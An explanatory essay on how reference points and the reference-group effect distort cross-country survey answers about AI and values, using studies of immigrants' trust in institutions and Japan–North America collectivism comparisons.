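# Reference points in cross-country data on attitudes to AI and on values

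## What people compare with when they answer a survey question

Pollsters now ask people in dozens of countries the same questions about artificial intelligence, and the average answers differ widely. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked whether the rise of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans said they were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Americans may think worse of AI than South Koreans do, know different AI systems, or live under different institutions. The two publics may also compare AI with different things.

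A *reference point* is the level of quality, or the situation, against which a person judges something. Reference points differ between countries because people's experiences do. Using surveys from 38 countries, Aksoy, Eichengreen and colleagues (2023) found in *Corruption Exposure, Political Trust, and Immigrants* that immigrants who had lived with corrupt institutions before they moved had more trust in the political institutions of their new country. People plausibly judge AI in a similar way, but this is an inference, and evidence about trust in parliaments does not settle how people judge chatbots.

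In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (a Likert scale is a row of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), Heine, Lehman and colleagues imagine two cultures whose men differ in average height. In one, the average man is 5'8", and a man of 5'9" feels a little tall. In the other, the average is 6'0", and a man of 5'11" feels a little short. If both are asked whether they are tall, the shorter man is more likely to agree. The researchers call this the *reference-group effect*, a distortion in comparisons between groups that arises because each group's members judge by their own group's norm. Their experiments supported it, but a later preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, calls the effect "alleged" and tests its premise on two large international surveys.

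### A simple model of the answer

Let *x* be the quality that a person perceives in a thing, *r* the reference level, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. Then:

judgement = *x* − *w* · *r*

The right-hand side can be rearranged as (1 − *w*) · *x* + *w* · (*x* − *r*). So *w* is the share of the judgement that depends on the gap between the thing and the standard, and the rest depends on the thing itself. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the standard, and someone with *w* = 1 considers only the gap. The person then converts the judgement into an answer option using personal cut-off points, the levels at which "poor" becomes "fair" and "fair" becomes "good".

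Suppose that two countries introduce the same AI chatbot to handle benefit claims, and that everyone perceives its quality as 6 out of 10. The existing benefit offices have quality 3 in country A and 8 in country B. With *w* = 0.5, people in A judge the chatbot at 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 and people in B judge it at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2. Country B would need a chatbot of quality 8.5 to match A's judgement, and even one of quality 8 would be judged lower than A's.

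The height example fits the same formula. One man is 2 inches taller than the other, but the norm he compares himself with is 4 inches higher, so the two men feel equally tall at *w* = 0.5. When *w* is higher than that, the shorter man feels taller.

However, the two examples differ in a way that matters for AI. When people rate themselves, the norm is the average of the people answering. The average judgement in each group then equals (1 − *w*) times the group's true average, so if *w* is the same everywhere, the gap between groups shrinks without changing direction, although individuals can still swap places, as the two men do. When people rate the chatbot, they compare it with something else, so a gap can appear where quality does not differ, or point the wrong way.

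Even for self-ratings, the tidy result requires people to know their group's average, and often they don't. Hanel (2018), in *The perception of family, city, and country values is often biased*, found that people underestimate the importance their compatriots give to the more important values and overestimate it for the less important ones. So *r* is the level people perceive, which an analyst cannot simply look up in the country's statistics.

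### Judgement shift and reporting shift

In the chatbot example, the reference point changes what people think of the service, which is a *judgement shift*. A *reporting shift* changes which answer option people pick without changing their opinion. Heine and colleagues explain how this can happen with a 1951 "rubber band" model of rating scales, in which people stretch the ends of the scale to fit the range they expect to meet. Someone used to services of quality 3 may call a 6 "good", while someone used to 8s uses that word only for a 7 or better, though both think the same of the chatbot.

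| | Judgement shift: A | Judgement shift: B | Reporting shift: A | Reporting shift: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived quality of the chatbot | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reference level | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Judgement | 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Cut-off for "good" | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Answer | good | not good | good | not good |

The answers in the bottom row are identical for a reason that does not depend on the particular numbers. If the cut-off for "good" rises with the reference level, as *c* + *v* · *r*, a person answers "good" when *x* − *w* · *r* is at least *c* + *v* · *r*, or equivalently when *x* − (*w* + *v*) · *r* is at least *c*. Because *w* and *v* affect the answer only through their sum, even an analyst who knew the true quality and the reference level in every country could not tell from the answers how much of the effect comes from people's opinions and how much from their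 use of the scale.

The distinction is crucial for most practical purposes. Under a judgement shift, people in country B really are less impressed with the chatbot than people in country A, and may avoid it or vote against it. Under a reporting shift, they are as content as people in A, and the scores would need correcting.

Research on how people judge personality suggests that reference points can affect more than the words people choose. In *How are personality judgments made?*, the results were the same whether participants answered on a seven-point scale, divided up 990 points or chose between two options. The context also changed whom participants hired and how large a bonus they gave in simulated workplace decisions, which a difference in the use of scale labels alone would not explain. These were judgements of people, and whether the same holds for judgements of AI remains untested.

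Cut-offs also depend on the questionnaire. Earlier research found that the numbers printed on a rating scale changed how respondents understood the question, and Uskul, Oyserman and colleagues (2013) predicted that this effect would vary with culture. The answer options matter too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that when Pew recently offered Americans a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Roser compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, so the wording changed the percentages but not which view was more common.

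Even the headline finding can differ between international surveys. In September 2026 Gallup and Pew each published results from 37 countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. These findings can both be right, because people can be hopeful about AI in general and gloomy about employment.

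### Other sources of the same gap

A *response style* is a habit of answering, such as agreeing or choosing extremes, whatever the question is about. Heine and colleagues mention a preference for the middle of the scale, which is stronger in some cultures than in others. In the model, a response style changes a person's cut-offs on every question, whereas a reporting shift changes them only where the reference level differs. One way to tell them apart is to ask about a quality whose normal standard might be the same across the world, such as hearing, which is Heine and colleagues' example. If two countries use the scale differently even on that question, the reference point is probably not the reason.

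The *deprivation effect* is the tendency to rate highly what one lacks. Heine and colleagues take the idea from Peng, Nisbett and Wong (1997), who noted that Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals", while Americans were more likely than Chinese to value "humility". Both results run against the usual view of the two cultures. Peng and colleagues suggested that people may value what they lack in their culture, but neither they nor Heine and colleagues tested this. The deprivation effect is easy to confuse with a judgement shift because poor conditions raise the rating in both cases, but the deprivation effect concerns how much people want something, while a judgement shift concerns how good they think it is. Someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor may rate access to medical advice as extremely important and still think the chatbot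 that provides it is mediocre.

Answers can also differ because people are judging different things. In the United States, 31% of people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These people were judging different governments, which may be enough to explain the gap. The same applies to jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of people in Australia and in South Korea expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 26% in Nigeria, as the Russian news agency АПН reported in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). An office worker in Seoul and a market trader in Lagos could give opposite answers and both be right, because they see different kinds of work around them.

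People may not have the same technology in mind. Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before its 2026 World Poll. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Participants also distinguished effects on themselves from effects on others, and the present from the future. One British participant was not worried personally but feared for the jobs of people early in their careers. People answering the same question about AI can therefore be thinking of a different *x*, even before they compare it with a reference point.

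### What people may compare AI with

The most obvious comparison is with the human service that AI replaces. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, among them better-tailored services, lower costs and fair treatment. "Better-tailored" invites a comparison with the service people have now. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that more than 40% of people in Estonia, Norway, the United Kingdom and several other countries had low confidence, while people in Korea and Switzerland were notably more positive. It names different experiences with digital government services as one possible reason. People who already have good online services might expect more of AI, which would fit the low confidence in Estonia but not the optimism in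 Korea, since both countries have highly developed digital government. The OECD did not measure what respondents were comparing AI with.

Some surveys name the comparison in the question. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs recurring international consultations on AI, found in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, based on rounds of about 1,000 people each, chatbots also ranked above faith and community leaders for trust, but below family doctors and public research institutions. Most polls leave respondents to choose the comparison, and someone who thinks of a politician will probably rate AI more favorably than someone who thinks of a doctor.

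The effect of local institutions in general is harder to predict, since they can influence opinion of AI in two opposite ways. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, distinguish a "stewardship pathway", in which people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, from a "substitution pathway", in which AI appeals because the humans now in charge are corrupt or ineffective. In the model, stewardship raises *x*, while substitution depends on a low *r*. If good institutions raise the perceived quality of AI at a rate *b*, so that *x* = *a* + *b* · *r*, the judgement becomes *a* + (*b* − *w*) · *r*. Better institutions then improve opinion of AI if *b* is larger than *w* and worsen it if *b* is smaller.

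A correlation between institutions and attitudes can therefore show at most whether substitution or stewardship is stronger. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found that among 47 countries, the more democratic ones accept and trust AI less, as one would expect if substitution outweighed stewardship. But democracies also differ from other countries in wealth, age and much else. The OECD found that individuals who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries are not necessarily more hopeful than low-trust ones. This is possibly because people within a country use similar services, so mainly *x* varies among them, while between countries *r* also varies and offsets the variation in *x*, but nobody has shown this. Flanders and Nungsari say their data cannot identify either pathway, because the survey did not ask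 whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

Earlier technology is another possible reference point. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the question whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. People who think highly of past technology therefore tend to view AI more favourably, the opposite of what we would expect if they used that technology as a standard for AI to meet. They seem to treat it more as evidence of what AI will bring, or else some people just like technology, old and new.

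Finally, people may compare the AI around them with AI elsewhere. Pew's 2026 survey, which covered more than 50,000 people between February and June, invited this kind of comparison directly by asking about trust in China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI. In some countries people trusted China most, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). These answers don't show whether people also hold a local chatbot to the standard of a foreign one.

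### The data at stake

Opinion polls are the most visible data of this kind, and governments and companies cite them when they decide where people will accept AI. Ratings of AI answers have a more direct effect, because developers train models on them. A rater who scores a single answer from 1 to 7 uses a reference point and a set of cut-offs. These matter less when a rater picks the better of two answers. If the same *w* · *r* is subtracted from both, it cancels, and only the difference in perceived quality is left.

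Value surveys, such as the World Values Survey that Flanders and Nungsari used, ask people what matters to them and what society should be like. They are a natural source of data for *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems reflect the values of many different people rather than one average. They are also the most exposed to the problem, because nobody can check a person's stated values against a measurement, as they could with a man's height. A developer who took the 1997 averages literally would build a model that promoted humility to Americans and free choice to Singaporeans.

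## What immigrants' trust in institutions shows

Americans and South Koreans differ in too many ways for a comparison of their answers about AI to isolate the effect of reference points. Immigrants to the same country are easier to compare. A Nigerian, a Romanian and a Swede living in Berlin deal with the same German parliament and police, but they grew up under very different ones. If their trust in German institutions varies with where they grew up, their reference points are a plausible explanation. In the model, *x* is roughly the same for all three and *r* varies.

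Migration researchers call an immigrant's habit of judging the new country by experience of the old one a *dual frame of reference*. The term comes from 1987 work on Central American immigrants in US inner-city schools, and later researchers applied the idea to working conditions and treatment by the authorities. Applied to political trust, the idea predicts that people from badly governed countries should trust their new government more than natives do. The opposite prediction is that immigrants bring their distrust with them, a worry some economists have raised in arguing for limits on immigration.

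### The gap between immigrants and natives

In *Low expectations or different evaluations*, Röder and Mühlau (2012) tested the first prediction with the European Social Survey, which is run across Europe every two years with the same questions. They used the rounds from 2002 to 2006, with 105,878 respondents in 26 countries. Of these, 6,137 were first-generation immigrants from 172 countries, and another 1,473 were born to immigrant parents in the country where they were surveyed. Respondents rated their trust in the parliament, the legal system, the police and politicians from 0 to 10. The four ratings add up to a score from 0 to 40.

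Röder and Mühlau measured the quality of a country's institutions with one score that combines the World Bank's six governance indicators, which include the rule of law and the control of corruption. They then subtracted the host country's score from the origin country's. The difference averaged −2.12 for first-generation immigrants, so most had moved to a better-governed country.

The analysis is a regression with three levels: individuals, their communities (for instance, all first-generation Turks in Germany) and countries of residence. It needs these levels because members of a community tend to resemble each other, and treating them as independent cases would make the results look more certain than they are. The regression also controls for age, gender, education, income and the quality of the host country's institutions.

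First-generation immigrants scored 0.80 points above comparable natives on trust in institutions. Once Röder and Mühlau included the difference in governance between immigrants' old and new countries, the gap became −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The governance difference is zero for natives by definition, so −0.09 is the estimated gap for an immigrant whose old country was governed as well as the new one, which means such an immigrant trusts the institutions about as much as natives do.

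Trust falls by 0.43 points for each point the old country's governance score rises relative to the new country's. Multiplying −0.43 by the average difference of −2.12 gives 0.91, which is close to the actual 0.89-point change in the gap, from 0.80 to −0.09.

But the effect is small. The gap of 0.80 points is only 0.11 standard deviations, since the variance between individuals is 51.33 and the standard deviation is therefore about 7.2 points. If you picked one immigrant and one comparable native at random, the immigrant would have higher trust about 53 times in 100. Averaged across the four questions, the gap is 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

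The same regression gives a rough value for *w*, the weight of the reference point in the model. Let *H* be the governance score of the host country and *O* that of the origin country. In western Europe, each point of *H* adds 2.37 points of trust for natives and immigrants alike. For an immigrant, the part of trust that depends on governance is therefore:

2.37 · *H* − 0.43 · (*O* − *H*) = 2.80 · *H* − 0.43 · *O* = 2.80 · (*H* − 0.15 · *O*)

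This has the form *x* − *w* · *r*, with *w* at about 0.15, well below the 0.5 in the chatbot example. The calculation assumes that people perceive institutions as the World Bank rates them. It is also imprecise, since the estimate of 2.37 has a standard error of 0.77, and values of *w* from about 0.1 to 0.3 would fit the data. Even if *w* is 0.3, people's trust depends much more on the institutions they live under than on the ones they left.

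### Length of stay, the second generation and values

If immigrants trust their new institutions because they remember worse ones, the extra trust should fade as those memories fade. Röder and Mühlau found that trust does fall with length of stay. Compared with immigrants who had been in the country for more than 20 years, those in their first year scored 3.00 points higher on trust, those who had been there for one to five years scored 1.39 higher, and those who had been there for 11 to 20 years scored 0.88 higher. Immigrants who spoke a foreign language at home also trusted institutions more than those who spoke the country's language.

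These results are weaker support than they seem. The survey compared people who had arrived at different times and did not follow the same people over the years. Trust could also decline for other reasons, such as experience of discrimination or better knowledge of the institutions, which would change *x* but not *r*. A more specific test is whether governance in the country of origin matters more to recent immigrants than to established ones. The estimates are consistent with this, at −0.43 for people who had arrived within the last ten years and −0.22 for the rest, but the difference is not statistically significant.

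The second generation fits the idea better in one respect. For people born in the host country, the quality of institutions in their parents' country made no difference to trust (−0.02, standard error 0.17). This is expected if the reference point comes from personal experience rather than from parents. But the second generation also trusted institutions 0.88 points less than natives did, and the governance of the parents' country does not explain this gap.

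Röder and Mühlau also expected low social status to reduce immigrants' trust less than natives', since immigrants may compare their position with that of people back home. As expected, living on benefits was associated with 1.51 points less trust among natives and a statistically insignificant 0.54 points less among immigrants. Income, however, had the same effect in both groups.

Another explanation is that immigrants from poorly governed countries trust institutions more because of their values, not because they expect less. They tended to be more religious and to care more about security, conformity and tradition, and people with such values trust institutions more wherever they come from. When Röder and Mühlau controlled for values, the effect of the governance difference shrank by about 30%. For immigrants who had stayed longer than ten years, the remaining effect (−0.15) was significant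 only at the 10% level.

### Comparing immigrants from the same country

Countries with bad government differ from well-governed ones in wealth, religion, schooling and much else, and any of these could affect how their emigrants answer. The study by Aksoy and colleagues therefore compares immigrants from the same country of origin who live in the same host country. Because corruption changes over time, two such immigrants born 20 years apart can have come of age under quite different levels of it.

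Their sample included 31,797 immigrants from later rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2004 to 2018. For each immigrant, they added up the home country's yearly corruption score, which runs from 0 to 1, over the ages 18 to 25, or until the person left. They measured trust as the average of 0-to-10 ratings for parliament, parties and politicians. The regression also controlled for birth year, year of arrival in each host country, and conditions in both countries at the time of the survey.

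One more unit of exposure to corruption raised trust by 0.053 points on the ten-point scale. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure (1.92 units) therefore raised trust by 0.10 points, or 0.044 standard deviations. The effect sounds bigger in a summary for a wider audience, *How origin country corruption shapes immigrants' political trust* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025), which reports that coming from a very corrupt country raises the probability that an immigrant trusts these institutions by six percentage points. The full paper's estimate is 0.8 percentage points per unit, so six points corresponds to the difference between no exposure and the maximum of about 7.6 units, and few pairs of immigrants differ by that much.

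Exposure is a running total, so someone who left home at 20 has less of it than someone who left an equally corrupt country at 30. The measure therefore mixes the level of corruption with age at migration. To check for this, Aksoy and colleagues compared only people who arrived at the same age, which gave a similar effect of 0.044. They also used corruption per year instead of the total.

Several other results are consistent with a reference-point effect. Corruption in the ten years before a person's birth had no effect on trust. The effect of exposure to corruption in the home country was about twice as large where the new country was much more democratic than the old one. It was smaller among people who followed the news in their new country, who presumably had more than memory to judge by. Even among the 3,652 immigrants who had moved to a more corrupt country, those with more exposure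 to corruption at home tended to have more trust, although this estimate is very uncertain.

Natives showed the opposite pattern. Those who had experienced more corruption in their own country between 18 and 25 trusted its institutions less.

| Group | Country whose corruption counts | Change in trust per unit of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation immigrants | Country of origin | +0.053 |
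| Second-generation immigrants | Country of residence | −0.037 |
| Natives without immigrant parents | Country of residence | −0.050 |

Early experience of corruption is associated with more trust in a different country's institutions and less trust in the institutions that were corrupt, so it does not make people easy to please in general.

### Which memories count, and for how long

Aksoy and colleagues found no effect of corruption that people experienced before age 18 or after 25. Superti and Gidron (2022), in *Too Old to Forget*, agree that childhood matters little, but they argue that the reference point forms in the months and years just before migration, when experiences carry the most emotional weight. They used four rounds of the European Social Survey in Israel, where all respondents face the same national institutions, and found that trust changed only among immigrants who were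 old enough on arrival to remember the institutions they left. Quaranta (2025), in *The formation of institutional trust among immigrants*, likewise found that the benefit of moving to a more democratic country depends on age at migration and length of stay.

The two accounts agree for people who emigrate in their early twenties. They differ for someone who leaves at 45, so an analyst estimating that person's *r* would have to choose between the country as it was 20 years before departure and as it was at departure.

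The studies also disagree about what happens as immigrants stay longer. In Röder and Mühlau's data, trust falls with length of stay. Superti and Gidron found that in Israel it keeps rising among people from less democratic countries and keeps falling among people from more democratic ones, as if each contact with the new institutions renewed the comparison. Aksoy and colleagues conclude that the effect persists, because its interaction with length of stay is statistically insignificant and very small. But the effect is 0.102 on arrival, and the interaction is −0.002 per year. At these rounded values, the effect would halve after 25 years, about as long as the average immigrant in the sample had stayed. Their data are compatible with both a lasting effect and a slowly fading one.

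### Trust carried over from the old country

There is also evidence that immigrants bring with them some of the level of trust found in their country of origin. In *Migrating trust*, Voicu and Tufiş (2015) used the 2008 European Values Study, with 56,559 respondents in 47 European societies, of whom 4,796 were born abroad. Their predictor was how much people in the country of origin trusted their government, not how good that government was. They measured each respondent's confidence in parliament, government and parties on a scale from 1 to 4.

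Among immigrants born in Europe, each additional point of average trust in the country of origin was associated with 0.32 points more confidence in the host country's institutions. Among all immigrants, the estimate was 0.06 and not significant. Voicu and Tufiş suspect that poor measurement explains the weaker result, since they had to combine figures for countries outside Europe from several surveys, some of which asked about the president or prime minister instead of the government. Trust among people in the host country was a stronger predictor in every version of the analysis, with estimates between 0.53 and 0.68. In *Immigrants' trust*, Grosse (2026) also found that the level of trust in the host country was the most important factor in immigrants' trust in other people.

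Carried-over trust and the dual frame of reference can both affect an immigrant's answer. A Dane who moves to Italy may bring a general willingness to trust governments, which raises their reported trust in Italian institutions, and a memory of efficient Danish offices, which lowers it. There is a hint of this in Voicu and Tufiş's results. The level of trust in the old country had a positive effect on immigrants' trust in their new institutions, while the old country's wealth had a negative effect. Since well-governed countries often have trusting populations, a study that measures only one of the two influences will tend to underestimate it.

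Voicu and Tufiş found no significant difference in political trust between immigrants and natives in most of the countries they examined. Immigrants had more trust in six countries, including Belgium, Britain and Switzerland, and less in Estonia, Kosovo and Slovakia. This is a reason for caution about the premise that immigrants trust institutions more than natives do. The 0.80-point difference that Röder and Mühlau found is an average across countries, with education, income and other characteristics held constant.

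### Who migrates

Emigrants are not a random sample of their home country's population. They may be more trusting than those who stay, or may leave because they despise their own government and admire another. Either would produce high trust in the new country's institutions even if immigrants never compared them with those back home.

Aksoy and colleagues have good arguments against the first possibility. They compare immigrants with other immigrants, so a trait that all emigrants share cannot explain the result. Exposure to corruption also did not predict trust in other people or in the United Nations, as it should have if it went with a trusting nature. The effect was larger, at 0.087, among people who had left a country the year after it was at war, many of whom had little choice about leaving.

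The second possibility is harder to exclude. When corruption is at its worst, the people who leave may be those who most want to live under honest institutions. Comparing only immigrants with the same origin and destination does not remove this selection, because it can change over time. Restricting the sample to immigrants from countries at war helps only partly, because the data record whether there was a war but not why each person left, and even refugees often have some choice about where they settle.

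Following the same people before and after they move would largely settle the matter. Voicu and Tufiş call this the ideal design but knew of no large dataset that allowed it, and Marino Fages (2023), in *Migration and Trust*, notes that data from before migrants moved are typically missing. Without such data, researchers can only compare emigrants with the people who stayed behind. Voicu and Tufiş made this comparison and found that emigrants from Russia, Belarus and Azerbaijan trusted the institutions of their new countries less than people who stayed said they trusted their own. Perhaps distrustful people are more likely to leave, or perhaps people in authoritarian countries are careful about what they tell an interviewer. Under either explanation, the result would be hard to predict from the quality of institutions alone.

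Immigrants in the same country also do not all deal with the same institutions. *Determinants of refugees' generalised and institutional trust* (Kanas, van Tubergen and Kosyakova, 2026) found that refugees in Germany who could not choose where to live trusted institutions less than other refugees did. If people from badly governed countries are more likely to arrive as refugees, and so to face such restrictions, then their *x* is lower too, and the studies above would understate the effect of the reference point.

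### Opinions or answer options

Even if the effect is real and selection does not explain it, it could be a reporting shift, meaning a difference in how people use the scale. An immigrant who grew up with a parliament whose members sold their votes may think the same of the Dutch parliament as a Dutch neighbour does, but give it an 8 where the neighbour gives it a 6, because "complete trust" means something different to someone who has never had reason to feel it.

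The result for the United Nations rules out a response style in which people from corrupt countries simply choose higher numbers for every institution. But it isn't evidence for a judgement shift over a reporting shift. A reporting shift changes the cut-offs only where the reference level differs, and the United Nations is the same organisation in an immigrant's old and new countries, so neither shift should affect trust in it.

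Statistical tests of the questionnaire do not help much either. Voicu and Tufiş tested for *measurement invariance*, which means that equal answers reflect equal attitudes in every group, and found that their three questions partly had it across the 47 societies. But such tests detect a question that works differently from the others. If immigrants rated parliament, government and parties all one step too high, the tests would not detect it, because the three answers would still fit together.

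Behaviour is more informative than survey ratings, since how people use a rating scale doesn't affect whether they vote. In Aksoy and colleagues' data, one standard deviation more exposure to corruption raised the probability of having voted in the last national election by about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 63%. Age at arrival is unlikely to explain this. According to The Loop's *Why do some migrants engage in politics while others do not?*, people who immigrated before age 13 are more likely to vote than those who came when they were older. Aksoy and colleagues count people who came as children as having no exposure, so early arrival would raise voting in the unexposed group and work against their result.

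This makes a judgement shift more plausible but doesn't prove it. The voting data are self-reported, and people tend to overreport voting. Someone who has lived under corrupt rulers may also value an honest election more, as the deprivation effect would suggest, without thinking better of the politicians on the ballot. None of these studies shows how much of the extra trust reflects opinion and how much reflects a different use of the scale.

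### From people who moved to people who stayed

International surveys about AI mostly reach people who live where they were born. Immigrants and natives differ in Aksoy and colleagues' study, so the result for immigrants may not apply to these respondents. The model may explain the difference. As with stewardship and substitution, past institutions have two opposite effects: they serve as evidence about the thing a person is judging (*b*) and set the standard for it (*w*). Corruption in Lagos is little evidence about the parliament in Berlin, so for an immigrant *b* is close to zero and the standard dominates. A native is judging the same institution that was corrupt in the past, so bad experience is good evidence about it, *b* is larger than *w*, and trust falls.

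Immigrants are useful to researchers because migration separates the standard from the evidence, which usually come together in ordinary life. The carried-over trust that Voicu and Tufiş found suggests that *b* is not quite zero even for immigrants. If so, the value of 0.15 is *w* minus *b*.

Whether people judge AI as immigrants judge the new country's institutions or the old one's probably depends on who runs it. Someone the benefits office has treated badly may also distrust the office's chatbot, but might find a foreign company's chatbot fair by comparison because it has no connection with the office. Bad institutions would then lower opinions of AI in the first case and raise them in the second. This is an inference from how people judge parliaments, and nobody appears to have tested it for AI.

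Few people who stay in their home country have lived under another country's institutions, but many have asked both a doctor and a chatbot about the same symptom. They can compare the two from first-hand experience, as an immigrant can compare two countries' institutions, and *w* might be higher as a result. It might also be lower, because an immigrant has years of experience with the old institutions and has left them for good, while someone who uses a chatbot can go back to the doctor the next day.

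If reference points affected opinions of AI only as much as they affect immigrants' trust, they would explain little of the differences between countries. The largest contrast in institutional quality in Aksoy and colleagues' data corresponds to a difference of about six percentage points in trust. The shares of Americans and South Koreans who are mainly concerned about AI differ by more than 30 points, even though their countries' institutions are much closer in quality than those extremes. Reference points could still reverse the order of two countries with similar scores, but most of a gap as wide as the American and Korean one has other causes unless reference points affect opinions of AI much more than they affect trust in parliaments.

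There seems to be no published work on whether immigrants' views of AI depend on the country they came from. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) comes closest in subject. It reports a 2019 survey that asked 524 AI researchers about AI policy and migration. However, the migration questions concern the researchers' preferences about moving, and people who build AI for a living are a poor guide to how the public judges it. Nobody seems to have repeated Röder and Mühlau's analysis with a question about AI in place of the four about institutions, although a survey that recorded country of birth and age at arrival would be enough for a first attempt.

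## Do reference points distort comparisons between countries?

Most people who answer international surveys have never lived abroad, so they have little reason to compare themselves with foreigners. Heine and colleagues mention a finding that 35-year-olds and 80-year-olds rate their own health about equally, presumably because people compare themselves with others their age. We still know that health declines with age because doctors can measure it. Researchers can't check values this way, so when they find no difference between two countries, they must decide whether none exists or whether the reference-group effect has hidden it.

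### The missing difference between Japan and North America

Psychologists faced this choice over collectivism, the tendency to put the goals of one's group before one's own. Many theories in cultural psychology relied on what critics call the "common view", that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans. In 1999, Heine and colleagues searched for questionnaire studies that had compared the two groups and found 76 comparisons, based on 21 measures. East Asians scored as more collectivist in 42 of them, and North Americans did in the other 34. If you tossed a fair coin 76 times, you would get at least 42 heads about one time in five.

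They then surveyed 14 professors at three North American universities who knew both cultures. All were specialists in Japan, and none were psychologists. On average, they had spent about 24 years in Japan and 26 in North America. The professors read 23 statements from a standard questionnaire and decided whether each was more characteristic of Japanese or of North Americans. Some statements measure independence, such as "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects", and others measure interdependence, such as "It is important for me to maintain harmony within my group".

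For each of the 23 statements, most of the experts gave the expected answer. For 16 of them, at most one expert disagreed, and only by saying there was no difference. Heine and colleagues used these 16 in their next experiment.

### Naming the comparison

If people normally answer by the norms of their own country, telling them whom to compare themselves with should change the result. Testing this requires participants who know both cultures. Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan, for 39 months on average, and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, who had spent about 8 months in North America. Everyone completed the questionnaire three times, once with the usual wording, once with "Compared to most Japanese" at the start of each statement, and once with "Compared to most North Americans".

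The last column of the table adds the Canadians' lead in independence to the Japanese lead in interdependence. This sum is positive if the common view is right, and a general habit of agreeing with statements does not affect it.

| Comparison named | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese | Combined gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
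| None | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 | 0.57 |
| The other culture | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 | 1.74 |
| Their own culture | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 | −0.64 |

Heine and colleagues measured effect sizes with eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a difference accounts for. For the combined pattern, it was 0.03 when the questionnaire named no comparison, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. It rose to 0.31 when participants compared themselves with the other culture. When they compared themselves with their own, the pattern reversed, with an eta squared of 0.08. The reversal makes sense for these participants, because a Japanese student who chooses to live in Vancouver may well feel independent by Japanese standards, and a Canadian back from three years in Japan may feel unusually considerate among Canadians.

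The experiment shows that the choice of reference point can reverse a comparison between two groups, but it is weaker evidence that reference points distort ordinary surveys. In the model (judgement = *x* − *w* · *r*), if both groups perceive the two norms alike, naming the other culture widens the gap by the same amount that naming people's own culture narrows it. The average of the two results, (1.74 − 0.64) / 2 = 0.55, is then the undistorted gap. This is almost the same as the gap of 0.57 when no comparison was named.

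So these participants' usual answers show no sign of distortion. They may have ignored norms unless told to consider them. Or, as Heine and colleagues suggest, people who have lived in both cultures may compare themselves with members of both, in which case the two groups had roughly the same reference point. Under either explanation, we can't infer what people who know only one culture do.

A larger experiment found that the comparison group named in the instructions usually makes little difference. Lenhausen, Bleidorn and Hopwood (2023), in *Effects of Reference Group Instructions on Big Five Trait Scores*, had 1,194 people rate their own personality seven times, first with no comparison named, then relative to various groups and to their own past and ideal selves. Average scores differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations between comparisons with people in general, close friends and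 family, people of the same age and people of the same gender.

That is what the model predicts if people think these groups have similar norms. Agreeableness is an exception for gender, since women tend to score higher on it than men. In Lenhausen and colleagues' data, women rated themselves as more agreeable than men did in every version except the one where people compared themselves with their own gender. This is the reference-group effect on a small scale. However, the researchers found no similar pattern for neuroticism, on which women also tend to score higher.

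Earlier results from the same participants suggest that people don't know whom they compare themselves with. When asked, 40% said "people in general", the most common answer, but participants' usual ratings were closest to the ones they gave when comparing themselves with people of their own age. A survey that asked respondents for their reference point might therefore get the wrong answer.

### Differences within countries

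In their last study, Heine and colleagues pooled questionnaires from their earlier research, none of which had specified whom respondents should compare themselves with. They reasoned that people in the same country share a reference point, so differences between cultural groups within a country should be visible even if differences between countries are not.

In Canada, they compared 679 students of European descent with 485 of Asian descent. In Japan, they compared 124 students who had spent time in a Western country, 13 months on average, with 427 who had not. The combined gap, calculated as before, was 0.38 within Canada and 0.36 within Japan, both in the direction of the common view. The gap between the two countries was only 0.04. Eta squared was 0.04 for each difference within a country, so these effects were small too. But the common view implies that the gap between countries should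 have been the largest of the three.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers formed the groups. Their Canadian average includes the Asian-Canadians and their Japanese average includes the returnees, which makes the countries look more alike. Calculated from the same published averages, the gap between European-Canadians and Japanese who had never spent time in the West is 0.40, no smaller than the gaps within countries.

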